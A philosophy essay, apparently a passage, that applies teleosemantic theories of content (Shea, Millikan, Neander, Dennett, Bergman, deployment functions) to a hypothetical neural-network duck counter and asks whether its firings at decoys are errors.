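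The duck counter may not meet Shea's robustness condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes. Closing is not a robust outcome, though it would be minimally robust if a change of light had the same effect. The duck counter also responds to only one cue. One could answer that an outline can produce countless pixel patterns at the sensor, depending on distance and angle, and that each is a different input. If that answer fails, R has no content on Shea's theory except what the engineer's design supplies.

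### Labels as a third candidate

During training, the network encountered ducks only through images and labels. If the engineer had labelled the five pieces of driftwood "duck", training on those images would have increased w even though they contained no ducks. So perhaps the function of the camera's output is to match the labels, and R is about neither ducks nor outlines.

Some of Shea's examples support this reading. When a monkey reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help to explain why it keeps reaching, but only getting the grape directly stabilises the behaviour, so that is the behaviour's function. When a child learns to clap because a parent smiles, the function of clapping is to make the parent smile. In the camera's training, only agreement with the label acted directly on the weights. Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* also finds contents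 close to the training signal. It applies a consumer-based theory to the lists of numbers with which some networks encode words, and argues that the lists' descriptive contents are facts about the contexts in which words appear. The case for such contents looks strongest when the training signal consists of text, as in the next-word prediction that *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes.

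But a plausible content that mentions labels is hard to state. If R means "this image has the label 'duck'", it is false all 100 times it fires on the new lake, even for the 20 real ducks, because nobody has labelled anything there. If R means "an annotator would label this 'duck'", its firing at a decoy is false only if the annotator would notice the plastic.

A better response accepts that the output's function was to match labels but denies that this makes R's content a label. On Millikan's and Shea's theories, content is what explains success in performing the function. The camera had no access to the labels when it produced its outputs. Its outputs matched them because a duck on the water usually showed its outline to the camera and also led the annotator to write "duck". In all 15 training images that contained a duck or the outline but not both, the label correctly recorded whether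 a duck was present. Ducks therefore explain why responding to outlines produced good scores, and neither the outlines nor the labels alone can explain this.

The argument depends on how the labels were chosen. An annotator who looked only at silhouettes would have labelled the driftwood "duck" and missed the diving birds. Outlines would then have explained the agreement, and responding to the decoys on the new lake would not be an error.

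The explanation of why R's responses earned good scores needs only the fact that the labels varied with ducks. Fodor's complaint about the teacher could be raised again here, because the engineer chose the labels with ducks in mind. An automatic device with no intentions could have supplied the same labels by testing the water for duck DNA. People would still have had to build the device and connect it to the training, but their reasons for doing so aren't part of the explanation.

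### Systems without the right history

If content depends on history, two systems can be physically identical yet differ in content. In Donald Davidson's 1987 thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a living person. Swampman walks and talks as the person would, but he has no ancestors and has learned nothing. Theories that tie content to history imply that, at first, none of his states is about anything.

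An artificial counterpart would be a network whose random starting weights happened to equal those of the trained duck counter. If cameras running the two networks were set up at the new lake, each would report 100 ducks. On a historical theory, the trained network would have made 80 mistakes and the untrained one none, because nothing in the untrained network represents ducks or anything else.

Shea accepts this consequence for simple systems and argues that it is correct. He imagines two machines made by chance. One, which we can call Catcher, reliably catches moving objects. The other, Misser, reliably lets them glance off the edge of its hand. If whatever a system reliably does counted as success, Misser would succeed with every miss. If an accident turned Catcher into a Misser, its new misses would count as successes too. We can call the misses failures only if catching objects in the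 past helped establish the machine's behaviour. These machines have no such past, so they have no successes or failures yet for representations to explain.

He also replies that a newly made system can acquire content quickly, because feedback begins to stabilise some of its behaviour as soon as it interacts with its surroundings. He does not claim that Swampman's conscious thoughts would lack content, since his theory covers only simpler states. Landau and Keren take this reply to show that language models need not have evolved in order to represent.

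The reply works less well for the duck counter's twin. Swampman can learn, but the twin's weights are frozen and nobody corrects its counts. The twin also cannot gain functions by surviving, because Shea says only organisms can gain them that way. It could therefore run for years without acquiring any underived content.

David Papineau has a different defence, as Shea reports. He argues that our practice of explaining behaviour by content came to rely on historical properties because actual thinkers have histories, and there are no swamp creatures that would require anything else. This is reasonable for a network that matches a trained one by luck, since nobody will ever meet one. But networks with unusual histories are common, because engineers routinely copy and edit weights.

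Copying is the easier case. A copy of the duck counter has had no training of its own, but Shea starts from a general pattern of explanation in which a system may exist because it *or its ancestors* produced some effect. If the engineer copied the weights because the original counted well, the copy exists because of what R did in the original. Biological inheritance works much the same way, so there is good reason to say that the copy inherits R's function and is wrong about the same decoys. However, Shea's clause on learning mentions only the system's own disposition, so one would have to extend it to cover copies.

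If a memory fault changes a weight so that R fires at swans, R keeps its old function and its firings at swans are errors, like Catcher's after its accident. If the engineer instead makes the same change on purpose, to count swans as well, at first only her purpose makes the new firings correct. If she then tries many edits and keeps the ones with the best scores, she is doing by hand what training does, and the surviving edits acquire selected functions.

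Some philosophers, including Timothy Schroeder and Bence Nanay, avoid these questions by basing functions on present facts. *The dilemma of ahistorical teleosemantics* argues that such theories make content depend either too heavily on current circumstances or, in the end, on history. In the case of the duck counter, if present circumstances fix what R is for, moving the camera to another lake could change what R means. One could reply that the new lake does not count because it is not the setting R is suited for, but it is hard to say why without mentioning the training.

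### Does the theory presuppose a user?

Yiling Wu (2026) raises a more general objection in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*. Wu accepts that natural selection involves no prior representation, but sees a difficulty with the consumer. Teleosemantics assigns content to states that a system already uses to guide what it does, but does not explain how a system with no representations first came to use a state in that way. According to Wu, anyone who cites "the right kind of use" to explain this has assumed what needed explaining. Wu extends the charge to Shea, who does without a dedicated consumer but still requires a suitable internal organisation.

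A teleosemanticist can answer that a state and its use may develop together. Before training, the duck counter had random weights, so it had no outline detector and nothing that relied on one. Gradient descent built both, and each adjustment followed from the loss without reference to content. Wu would grant that this explains how a network comes to have a statistical encoding, a state that compresses regularities in its data. The dispute is over whether it also explains how the network comes to have a state that it uses in a way that is sensitive to what the state is about.

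The duck counter probably does not take that step. When R fires, the total goes up by one, and it would do so whether R were about ducks, outlines or nothing. Millikan would not require more, since a beaver's dive is hardly more sensitive to what the signal is about. Wu does require more, including that a failure count as one within the system's own organisation and not just to an observer. R's training history can make "duck" the best candidate for its content, but it does not make a failure count as one for the system itself.

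## Whether the content is the object or its appearance

Philosophers who tie content to selection still disagree about decoys. Their standard example is the frog *Rana pipiens*, whose visual system Jerome Lettvin and three colleagues described in 1959. When a small dark thing crosses the frog's field of vision, a state in its brain becomes active and its tongue shoots out. In a pond the thing is often a fly, but a pellet from an air gun triggers the same response.

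Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, sets out how such a mechanism would have helped ancestral frogs. Slightly condensed, the steps are:

1. A dark speck crosses the frog's field of vision.
2. The speck casts an image on the retina.
3. The nervous system responds with a state whose features match the image's position and velocity.
4. That state makes the frog turn its head and shoot out its tongue.
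5. The tongue meets the speck, and the frog swallows it.
6. The speck is an insect. It nourishes the frog, which is then more likely to breed and pass the mechanism on.

Every step helps to explain why frogs have the mechanism today, so the state might mean "this pattern on the retina", "small, dark, moving thing", "fly" or "food". If it means "fly" or "food", the frog is wrong about the pellet. If it means either of the other two, the frog is right. R might likewise mean "this pattern of pixels", "outline" or "duck".

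Karen Neander noticed that such candidates form a series. The frog tracks small, dark, moving things in order to track flies, and it tracks flies in order to track food. She called contents near the visible cue "low" and contents near the benefit "high". *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (Bergman 2021) also uses these terms. "Duck" is a high content for R, but Neander's own theory assigns low contents.

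### Neander's case for appearances

Neander starts from the mechanism that produces the representation. For her, a visual system has a *response function* if selection favoured it for entering a certain state in response to a certain kind of cause. The state then represents that kind of cause. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. It does not respond to nutritional value, and selection could not have favoured a sensitivity that no ancestral frog had. So the state means roughly "small, dark, moving thing there". A frog with healthy vision that snaps at a pellet has therefore seen it correctly, even though the pellet is not food.

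This leaves room for some error, though less than one might expect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a frog with damage to its thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. Neander would count these as misrepresentations, because the state now occurs in response to things that are not small, dark specks.

Much of her evidence comes from toads. Jörg-Peter Ewert put a toad in a glass vessel, moved cardboard shapes around it and counted how often it turned towards them. A narrow stripe moving lengthwise, as a worm does, made the toad turn often. The same stripe moving broadside produced few turns or none. Ewert also recorded from cells in the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain. One class of cells, T5(2), likewise fired strongly for the lengthwise stripe and weakly for the broadside one.

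The visible configuration of the moving stripes can explain why the toad turned towards one and not the other, but nutritional value cannot, since none of the cardboard was edible. Philosophers on both sides can accept that this shows what the cells respond to. To get from this response to a claim about content, Neander argues that scientists attribute contents to explain a capacity, in this case the toad's ability to pick out prey by sight. An explanation that began with a state meaning "food" would leave out how the toad gets from visible features to its prey. In *How Frogs See the World* (2012), Peter Schulte also wants to replace intuitions about what frogs see with an empirical test. He and Neander both object that the content "food" fits badly with mainstream theories of vision, on which a visual system represents surface features before anything deeper.

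Neander also argues from malfunction. She finds it strange to attribute an error to a frog whose visual system is working exactly as designed. People often make mistakes without any malfunction, but she puts this down to learning and inference, since a sound method can still lead to a false conclusion. This argument is harder to apply to the duck counter. Its network acquired R by learning, as in the human cases, but it doesn't infer ducks from outlines when R fires.

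If Neander's theory extends to R, then R means "outline", so all five driftwood firings in training and the 80 decoy firings on the new lake are correct.

### The case for food

Ruth Millikan's theory, which bases a representation's content on what its consumer needs to succeed, supports the high reading. The frog's tongue and gut benefit from the state only when it leads to a meal. Catching small, dark, moving things would never have preserved the mechanism if none of them had been nutritious, and the visual cue that triggered the snap makes no difference to the meal. The presence of food therefore explains the consumer's success, so the state is false when a pellet triggers it.

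In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau reasons similarly about monkeys' alarm calls. The monkeys run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up for an eagle alarm and look down for a snake alarm. He takes each call to be true when the response would help the monkeys survive. A leopard alarm would be false if a shadow set it off, however much the shadow looked like a leopard.

Millikan also asks how a tortoise could ever think "chow this way" if a state could represent only the properties that cause it, since the tortoise can't see that something is nutritious. This is a good objection to a general theory of representation, but Neander offers hers only for sensory states. She can say that the tortoise sees something green and that a later state, if the tortoise has one, represents the green thing as food.

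The argument for food goes back to Millikan's earlier work. Bergman cites a 1991 paper for it and describes Millikan's more recent paper, *Teleosemantics and the Frogs*, as a different take on the question.

Paul Pietroski devised a case against high contents. The kimu are imaginary creatures who could not see colour until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things trigger. They enjoy this state, so each morning they climb a hill to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers avoid them. On Millikan's theory, the state means that the place is free of snorf. But the kimu may never have seen a snorf or be able to recognise one, and if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would happily join them. Carolyn Price defends Millikan's verdict on the grounds that avoiding predators is a better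 reason for climbing a hill than seeing red. Even if it is, a creature that enjoys red already has a reason to climb.

Neander also objects that high contents have no natural stopping point. A male hoverfly chases females, but only fertile females that lived long enough to lay eggs helped his ancestors leave descendants. If the content is whatever full success required, he is mistaken whenever he chases an infertile female, or one that a bat is about to eat. Millikan answers that a condition can be part of the content only if the system producing the representation can also pick up information about it, which excludes whether a bat is about to eat the female. Manolo Martínez disputes whether this requirement excludes enough conditions.

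The duck counter is less vulnerable to this objection than the hoverfly. A hoverfly's reproductive success depends on a long chain of later events, but the counter's training loss depended only on its output and the label. Counting a duck correctly lowered the loss by the same amount whether the duck died the next day or raised ten ducklings. So the high reading of R goes no further than "duck", or at worst "duck with a correct label".

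Other philosophers, including Artiga in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argue for a content between the two extremes. Nicholas Agar proposes that the frog's state means "small, dark, moving food", which includes every property that contributed to selection. Martínez prefers the natural kind that explains why these properties go together, so the content is something like "fly". Applied to R, Agar's proposal gives "duck with a duck's outline showing" and Martínez's gives "duck", and both are false when R responds to a decoy.

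### Properties that always occur together

Fodor doubted that selection could decide between such readings. He imagined a frog in a pond where all flies, and only flies, are small, dark and moving. Snapping at flies would then be as adaptive as snapping at small, dark, moving things, because the same snaps would do both. We could describe the function of the frog's detector either way, and if the detector's content depends on which description we choose, no natural fact has fixed that content.

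The usual reply relies on Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* objects and selection *for* a property. Sober's example was a toy with holes that let only the smallest balls through. If all the smallest balls are green, the toy selects green balls, but it selects them for their size, because their colour doesn't affect whether they get through. Papineau and others can use the distinction to set aside properties that made no causal difference. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, calls this kind of argument the most common reply to the indeterminacy problem, and notes that Goode and Griffiths had seriously attacked it.

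The distinction is of limited use for the frog because both properties made a difference. The speck's appearance triggered the snap, and its nutritional value kept the frog alive. In a parallel example from the encyclopedia, a change in antelopes' haemoglobin increases their oxygen uptake, which lets them graze on higher ground, find better pasture and have more young. Selection favours the change for all of these effects. This problem would remain even if some small, dark, moving things were not flies.

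Fodor's supposition is false of the duck counter, because 15 of the 1,000 training images contained a duck without the outline or the outline without a duck. R performed its function on all 15 if that function was to respond to outlines, and failed on all 15 if it was to respond to ducks. The labels were based on the ducks, so the counter got exactly these images wrong, which supports the view that R's function was to respond to ducks.

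Because of the 15 images, the trained network's estimate of the probability of a duck stops at about 0.99 when R fires. When R is off, the best estimate is 10/505, or about 0.02. If the labels had followed outlines instead, training would have pushed these estimates towards 1 and 0.

If we delete the 15 images and train a new network on the other 985, every duck in the training set shows its outline and nothing else has that outline. The two figures then approach 1 and 0 whether the labels follow ducks or outlines, and Fodor's objection applies in full. Someone who claims that R's content is "duck" would have to appeal to how the annotator would have labelled a piece of driftwood, although the training set contained none. It is odd that a cleaner set of images would make R's content less definite, but this seems to follow if content depends on what explained success in training.

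The 15 images show that the score depended on ducks, but this doesn't refute Neander. She would say that R's detector represents only the outline, because it could not distinguish a duck from duck-shaped driftwood.

A more contrived rival, "duck before the camera moved, or decoy afterwards", is also consistent with all 1,000 images. Bergman discusses a similar candidate content for the frog, "insects up to some date and pellets from then on". He thinks teleosemanticists may rule it out by distinguishing natural from gerrymandered resemblances, a distinction philosophers need for many other purposes.

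### Why not the sensor?

Low contents have the opposite difficulty. R's detector responds to an outline on the lake only by responding to a pattern of pixels, so one could argue that R represents the pixels. This is the distality problem, and neuroscientists face it too. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that, if correlation is all that matters, certain cells in the visual cortex could equally represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or a small piece of texture.

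Dretske's magnetic bacteria, which reach oxygen-free sediment by following the local magnetic field, are the simplest example of the problem. A second sensor would not solve it, because if the bacteria could also find the sediment by dim light, their internal state might mean "magnetic north or dim light". Dretske therefore required that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant thing, so that there would be no fixed list of nearer causes for its state to represent. But this seems to rule out error in innate perception, and he later dropped it as a general requirement.

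Neander's solution is to add a condition about means. In outline, a sensory state R represents C, and not some nearer cause, if:

1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
2. if selection also favoured it for producing R in response to the nearer cause, that was because doing so was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

The frog responds to patterns of light as a means of responding to small, dark, moving things, and not the reverse, so the light is not part of the content.

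In the duck counter, however, this condition may pick out a more distant content than Neander would want. A duck's biology gives it its outline, whereas a fly's nutritional value doesn't make it small or dark, so being a duck is a more distant cause of R. Training favoured responding to outlines as a means of responding to ducks, which by the second condition would make "duck" the content. Neander could reply that R is not sensitive to whether something is a duck, since a plastic copy would set it off just as well. But so would a photograph that produced the same pixels, so this test seems to exclude the outline on the lake too.

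Schulte thinks that Neander's condition is consistent but gives the wrong contents in some cases, possibly including smell. His modified theory appeals to *constancy mechanisms*, which keep a perceptual state steady while the stimulation from an object changes. When a friend walks away, her image on your retina shrinks, but she does not look as if she were shrinking, because your visual system allows for distance. Roughly, Schulte's proposal is that the state represents the distant feature because that is what remains the same across the varied stimulation to which the system has the function of responding. (Tyler Burge also gives constancies a central role in perception.)

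R passes a modest version of this test. An outline produces different pixels at different distances and angles, and R fires for all of them. That supports the view that R is about something on the lake, not the sensor. A critic could still list all the pixel patterns that set R off and say that R means "one of these", much as Dretske feared. Justin Garson has disputed whether constancy mechanisms solve the problem, and Schulte has replied. Even if the mechanisms do solve it, they won't separate ducks from decoys, because a good decoy has a duck's shape at every distance and from every angle.

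### Could both readings be right?

Bergman suggests that the frog's state has several contents. A theory is semantically indeterminate, in his sense, if a single state meets its conditions for having more than one content. Philosophers usually count this against a theory. Bergman thinks it may be an accurate description of some states, and proposes to judge indeterminate theories by the two criteria that he applies to any other:

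- *Theoretical adequacy*: the theory accounts well for the roles that we expect content to play. He names three. Content sets a standard that a state can fail to meet, it makes sense of the behaviour that the state produces, and it is something that the state carries information about.
- *Extensional adequacy*: the theory accounts well for the contents that people attribute to states before they have a theory.

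He argues that several contents together can meet the criterion of theoretical adequacy better than one. Each sets its own standard, and some are better suited to one role than to another. The frog's state is a better indicator of specks than of insects, but its snap makes more sense if an insect is there. Martínez has a formal version of this contrast, which the duck counter's figures can illustrate if a right count stands in for a meal:

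| If R means | Firings that are true, training | True firings that add a real duck, training | Firings that are true, new lake | True firings that add a real duck, new lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Outline" | 100% | 99% | 100% | 20% |
| "Duck" | 99% | 100% | 20% | 100% |

In training, it hardly mattered whether R meant "outline" or "duck". On the new lake, R is accurate if it means "outline", but it is of little use for counting ducks. If it means "duck", it is usually false there, though useful when true.

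On extensional adequacy, Bergman points out that philosophers disagree about what the frog's state represents even before they theorise. If the state has both contents, that would explain why people who study how the eye processes information prefer "speck", while people who study how frogs survive prefer "insect". Disagreement alone is weak evidence, since philosophers disagree about many questions that have one right answer. Bergman has a stronger argument that each proposed content corresponds to a real standard set by the frog's history, so which of them we call "the content" may be only a verbal matter. He acknowledges that his basic version of teleosemantics has a weakness, because it also counts the image on the retina as a content, which hardly anyone accepts. He leaves open whether to tolerate this or adopt a stricter theory. In 2021 he also supported his view by comparing this indeterminacy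 to the vagueness of words like "bald", but by 2024 he had concluded that vagueness is probably something different.

If Bergman is right, error is a matter of "degree and respect". A state is correct to the extent that the present occasion resembles the past successes that explain why the state exists. Those successes involved both an outline and a duck, so when a decoy sets off R, R is right about the outline and wrong about the duck, and there is no further fact about whether it is simply false. If a short circuit sets off R above empty water, R is wrong about both. If the short circuit happens while a duck is diving, R is right about the duck and wrong about the outline.

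One may object that a representation cannot be true in one respect and not in another. Bergman answers that being correct may not be the same as being true, at least for states that are not like sentences. He admits that he must then explain how we can call representations true at all.

Bergman does not think that all content is indeterminate. He describes the frog's state as having one kind of cue and one kind of effect, and the same is true of R. Beliefs are different because many kinds of evidence can produce them and they can guide many kinds of action, so no single cue or use can fix their content. The best candidate is the condition on which all the uses depend. Bergman imagines a frog that learns to ignore specks when it has just heard the pop of an air gun. If its state meant only "speck", the frog would have learned to miss things that were really there, so it seems better to say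 that the state meant "fly" or "food" all along. By the same reasoning, if a camera learned to recognise ducks by their calls and wakes, and to ignore the shine of plastic, there would be a stronger case that it represents ducks and is wrong about decoys. Schulte suggested to Bergman that what the state represents might instead change from one list of cues to another as the frog learns.

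## Theories that tie content to designers' and users' purposes

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the name *two-bitser* for the device in American soft-drink machines that accepts quarters (25-cent coins, also called two bits). He called the state that it enters on accepting a coin Q. One would normally say that Q means "this is a genuine US quarter". But the two-bitser rejects some good quarters, and some metal slugs put it into Q. These slugs cause Q just as lawfully as quarters do, so anyone who knew enough about the device's workings could predict which ones would fool it. There is therefore no physical reason to prefer "quarter" to "quarter or slug" as the meaning of Q. According to Dennett, the only reason comes from the shared intentions of the people who design, build, own and use the machine.

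Suppose someone moves the machine to Panama. Panamanian quarter-balboas from 1966 to 1984 have their own design and lettering, but American mints struck them from the same stock as US quarters, with the same weight, thickness and diameter, so a standard machine accepts both. A quarter-balboa puts the two-bitser into the same physical state as a US quarter does, but in Panama the quarter-balboa is the right coin and the US quarter counts as a slug.

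Dennett says that whether the machine makes an error when it accepts its first quarter-balboa depends on how it came to be there, although after ten years of accepting quarters it might seem to mistake the coin for a quarter out of habit. If the local Pepsi franchise holder chose the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, then that is what it is now for, and its response to the first coin is correct. If it arrived by accident, its response to the first coin means nothing, though people may soon put it to use and so give its later responses a meaning. Dennett thinks that once we know these facts, there is nothing deeper to discover about what the machine's state means.

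The duck counter's move to the new lake was different, because the engineer still wanted to count ducks, so its 80 firings at decoys are errors by Dennett's standard.

### Are animals different?

In a discussion with Dennett, Fodor dismissed the example of a vending machine that accepts slugs as irrelevant, on the grounds that artifacts have only derived content. Dennett, who had raised the example, had never accepted that minds differ from artifacts in this way, and he interpreted animals and people by the same rules as artifacts.

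To make this plausible, Dennett asks you to imagine wanting to live in the 25th century. You will sleep in a capsule until 2401, so you build a robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger. Since you can't supervise it, the robot has to make its own plans, learn from its errors and bargain with other robots. Over the centuries it may even adopt projects that you would have hated. If artifacts can have only derived content, the robot's plans are about energy and danger only because you built it to protect you. Richard Dawkins had described animals as "survival machines" that natural selection built to preserve their genes, so Dennett argues that if the robot's content is derived, ours is too.

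This argument uses "derived" in a broad sense. Natural selection has no thoughts, as Dennett insists, so nobody's prior intentions gave the frog's visual state its content, and that content is original in the usual sense. Dennett can still claim that content is always relative to a function, and that where the evidence supports two functions equally well, there is no fact about which is the real one.

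Dennett's example is a visual mechanism, common from fish to humans, that responds strongly to patterns with a vertical axis of symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that in nature almost the only things with such a pattern are animals facing the viewer. The mechanism's response might therefore mean "vertical symmetry here" or, roughly, "someone is looking at you". A fish that prepares to flee from a symmetrical piece of debris is mistaken only on the second reading. Dennett favours readings like the second because they show why the mechanism is useful. An engineer might well choose a crude, fast predator detector and accept false alarms. But Dennett denies that there is a principled way to specify the content more exactly than the mechanism's uses do.

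Dennett's realist opponents reply that there are such facts about minds, whether or not an interpreter can find them. Suppose Jones, who knows horses, is taken to a planet where the animals that look like horses belong to another species. When he sees one, he either wrongly believes that it is a horse or rightly believes that it is one of the local animals. Realists hold that one of these descriptions is true of him (unless the journey has left him with neither belief), and that which one is true doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. Saul Kripke, in a passage he partly attributes to Wittgenstein, appeals to self-knowledge. A person seems to know directly that she means addition by "plus", whereas what counts as a machine's malfunction depends on its designer. This appeal doesn't work for frogs, and Dennett doubts that introspection can settle the matter even for people.

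Dretske's reply is more relevant to trained networks. When Dennett described the robot to him, Dretske said that an artifact could not have original content when first made but might acquire it by learning. Dennett answered that if learning can give a state a function, evolution can do the same for innate states, and that neither process fixes the state's meaning permanently. Dennett's first point is persuasive. His second shows that functions can change, but a function that changes over generations may still be definite at any one time.

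The frog also differs from the two-bitser in that its content doesn't depend on what anyone wants from it, even if that content is somewhat indeterminate. A Panamanian businessman can make quarter-balboas the right coins for his machine by putting it to a new use, but nobody can make air-gun pellets nourish a frog.

### Deployment functions

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) defends a theory of this kind for AI systems alone. ("Etiological" functions are those that come from a thing's history, such as selected functions, and "metasemantics" is the study of what gives things their content.) Its starting point is that AI systems are artifacts, which people make and use for their own purposes, so human intentions may help to determine what the parts of these systems represent. It gives two definitions:

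- A system has a *deployment function* to do X if agents design, deploy or use it to do X.
- A component has a deployment function to do F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

For example, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function, even if it was trained only to predict the next word of a text.

The component definition has to allow for engineers' ignorance, since they do not write the inner workings of a trained network by hand and often do not know what its parts do. The proposal's analogy is Roman marine concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans did not know about these structures, but according to the proposal, the minerals still had the function of forming them, because that is how the minerals contributed to what the Romans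 wanted the concrete to do. In the same way, R can have a function that the engineer has never thought about.

The theory has to meet three requirements:

1. *Normativity.* There has to be a difference between a component's failing and its merely doing something else. On Robert Cummins's weaker notion, a component's function is just its role in some capacity of the system. R plays a faultless role in the camera's capacity to count outlines, so that notion finds nothing wrong at the new lake. A deployment function sets a standard, because the camera is supposed to count ducks.
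2. *Misrepresentation.* If a component's function is to carry information about something and it fails to do so, it fails to contribute to what the system is for, and so it misrepresents.
3. *Explanatory relevance.* The functions should be the ones that matter to researchers who study the insides of networks in order to predict failures and improve performance at current tasks.

According to the proposal, selected functions meet the first two requirements as well, so the case for replacing them rests on the third.

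The definitions favour "duck" as R's content, though they do not settle the matter by themselves. R contributes to counting ducks both by firing at outlines and by indicating ducks. When R fires at a decoy, it has responded correctly to an outline, but the count is still wrong. If R's function is to indicate ducks, R and the camera fail together, which satisfies the second requirement.

Taken literally, the definition might give R no function at the new lake, because R makes the total there less accurate. With R working, the camera reports 100 ducks where there are 20, so the total is off by 80. With R switched off, it would report none and be off by only 20. If R has no function there, its firings can't be errors about ducks. The best reply is that we can identify R's contribution from the occasions on which the camera does what its users want. On each of the 20 such occasions at the new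 lake, R raised the count because a duck was there. The other 80 firings are failures to make that contribution. This reply needs no facts about training, but like Millikan's theory it treats successes as more informative about content than failures, even when successes are rare.

Under the proposal, a component also counts as malfunctioning when it fails to make its characteristic contribution. "Malfunctioning" is a strong word for a response triggered by a decoy, since no part of the camera has broken. It would be safer to say only that R misrepresents.

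Whether deployment functions explain more than selected functions depends on what one wants to explain. Deployment functions determine which outputs are failures, but other facts are needed to explain why the failures happen. If an annotator labels silhouettes and a warden later uses the camera to count ducks, the training history favours "outline" while the deployment favours "duck". The warden's technician needs the deployment standard to see that anything has gone wrong. But to predict that the camera will report 100 ducks, she has to know that R responds to outlines, and to learn why it does, she has to look at the training.

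### Can an opaque network have an intended function?

Hurshman challenged theories based on design in a 2024 paper, *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* In the abstract on PhilPeople, he argues that opaque machine-learning models cannot have functions on the leading theory of this kind, the "ICE theory" of Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas. Roughly, on this theory, people can ascribe a function to an artifact only if they have good reason to believe that it has a certain capacity and that this capacity helps their plan for using it succeed. Machine-learning models come from automated optimisation, and even their developers may not understand how they work.

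*Doing without etiological functions* takes Hurshman's argument to apply to the components of such models, and answers it with the example of the Roman concrete. It argues that engineers need no beliefs about R, because R's function follows from what it contributes to the whole. This is a good answer for components. But the example cannot show that an opaque system as a whole has a function, because it assumes that the Romans had already given the concrete one. If Hurshman is right about whole models, R has no system-level function to contribute to.

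A defender can reply that people can have good reason to believe that something works without knowing how. The Romans could see that their harbour walls survived, and the engineer could see that the camera classified 985 of 1,000 training images correctly. Her evidence is worse than theirs in one respect, because the Romans observed the concrete in the seawater it had to withstand, while the training images contained no plastic decoys. Her results gave her good reason to believe that the camera could count ducks at the first lake, but little reason to trust it at a lake full of decoys.

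The definition of a deployment function avoids this problem because it doesn't require justified belief, only that people design, deploy or use the system for the task. But this makes functions very easy to acquire. A gambler who uses a network to predict lottery numbers gives it the function of predicting them, although it can't. That may be harmless, because no component helps predict the numbers, so none acquires a content about them. Dennett was more cautious about relying on what people say a thing is for. Someone might try to make a pocket watch and produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. In such cases, he thought, what the object does well is often a better guide to its function than what its maker intended.

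### Looking outside the machine

Opacity would matter less if the facts that fix content were outside the network. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) defend *externalism*, the view that content depends partly on things outside the system, such as its history, its surroundings and the people around it. They compare content to money. A chemist could analyse every fibre of a banknote without learning that it is money, because that depends on the institutions and habits of the people who use it. Philosophers developed externalism for human speakers and thinkers, and Cappelen and Dever want to free it from features peculiar to humans so that it can also apply to machines.

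Towards the end of the book they ask what makes something a stop sign detector. The question matters because of *adversarial perturbations*, small changes to an image that hardly affect what a person sees but make a network classify it wrongly. An externalist can hold that a network detects stop signs even if a few altered pixels can stop it from recognising one. The failure need not mean that the network only ever detected some pattern of pixels that usually comes with stop signs, because how the network works is only part of what determines its content. If its relations to things outside it make it a stop sign detector, then it is a stop sign detector that has misclassified the altered image.

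In this example, as with the diving duck, the object is present but the cue is missing. The same reasoning applies to the decoy, because facts outside the network could make R represent ducks even though it responds only to an outline.

Externalism, however, does not specify which outside facts count. Training history and users' purposes both lie outside the network's present state, so a teleosemanticist can accept the whole stop sign argument. A test case would be a network that nobody trained but that people use. According to historical theories, the earlier network whose random weights happen to match the duck counter's makes no errors. But if the engineer installs it at the lake to count ducks, it has the same deployment function as the original and makes the same 80 errors. This verdict has some support in a wider dispute about functions. *Selection is Inescapable* reports an argument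 by Dong and Piccinini that new artifacts are clearly functional although nothing has selected them. A newly invented can opener, for instance, is for opening cans before anyone has opened one with it.

### A change of owner

Suppose that the engineer sells the duck counter to a firm that rents out plastic decoys and wants to know how many are afloat. The firm leaves the camera where it is. The sale takes effect at midnight, and in the morning R fires at the same 100 objects as the day before. How many of the firings are false depends on what the owner wants to count:

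| Owner's purpose | True firings | False firings |
|---|---|---|
| Count ducks | 20 | 80 |
| Count decoys | 80 | 20 |
| Count anything duck-shaped | 100 | 0 |

If R's content follows the owner's purpose, R came to mean "decoy" overnight, although nothing in the camera or on the lake changed. One may object that a representation's content should depend at least partly on how the system works.

The best reply develops the comparison with money. A banknote can stop being legal tender at midnight without any change in the paper, and this changes what people can do with it. Similarly, R's content is supposed to explain why the camera succeeds or fails at its job, and the firm has given it a new job. The content isn't supposed to explain why R fires, which the outline and the weights already explain. The change also isn't retroactive. If the engineer kept a record of the previous day's count, it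 still means that there were 100 ducks, and it is still wrong.

This is a convincing account of how well the camera serves its owner, but less clearly an account of what R represents. Hunters put out decoys because passing ducks mistake them for ducks. The mistake serves the hunters' purpose, but it is still a mistake. If training gave R the content "duck", the firm could likewise be profiting from 80 errors a day. A defender of deployment functions has to either deny that training gives R its own content or accept that R has two contents, one from its training and one from its current use.

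Other theories of artifacts make content less sensitive to a single sale. Artiga (2023), in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, argues that an artifact's function depends on reproduction as well as intention. Hurshman has proposed that an artifact's function is whichever of its effects help its kind persist. On a view like his, one firm's purchase might not change what R means, but R's meaning could change if manufacturers kept producing the camera because it sold well as a decoy counter. The change would be gradual, and for a time R might have no definite content. The drawback is that a one-off device with a clear use might have no function, or the wrong one.

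### Users who want different things

The owner's purpose doesn't settle whether a firing is an error if two people use the camera at once for different purposes. Suppose a warden who wants to count ducks shares its output with the decoy firm. When a decoy triggers R, the firing is false by the warden's standard and true by the firm's, but it can't be both true and false without qualification.

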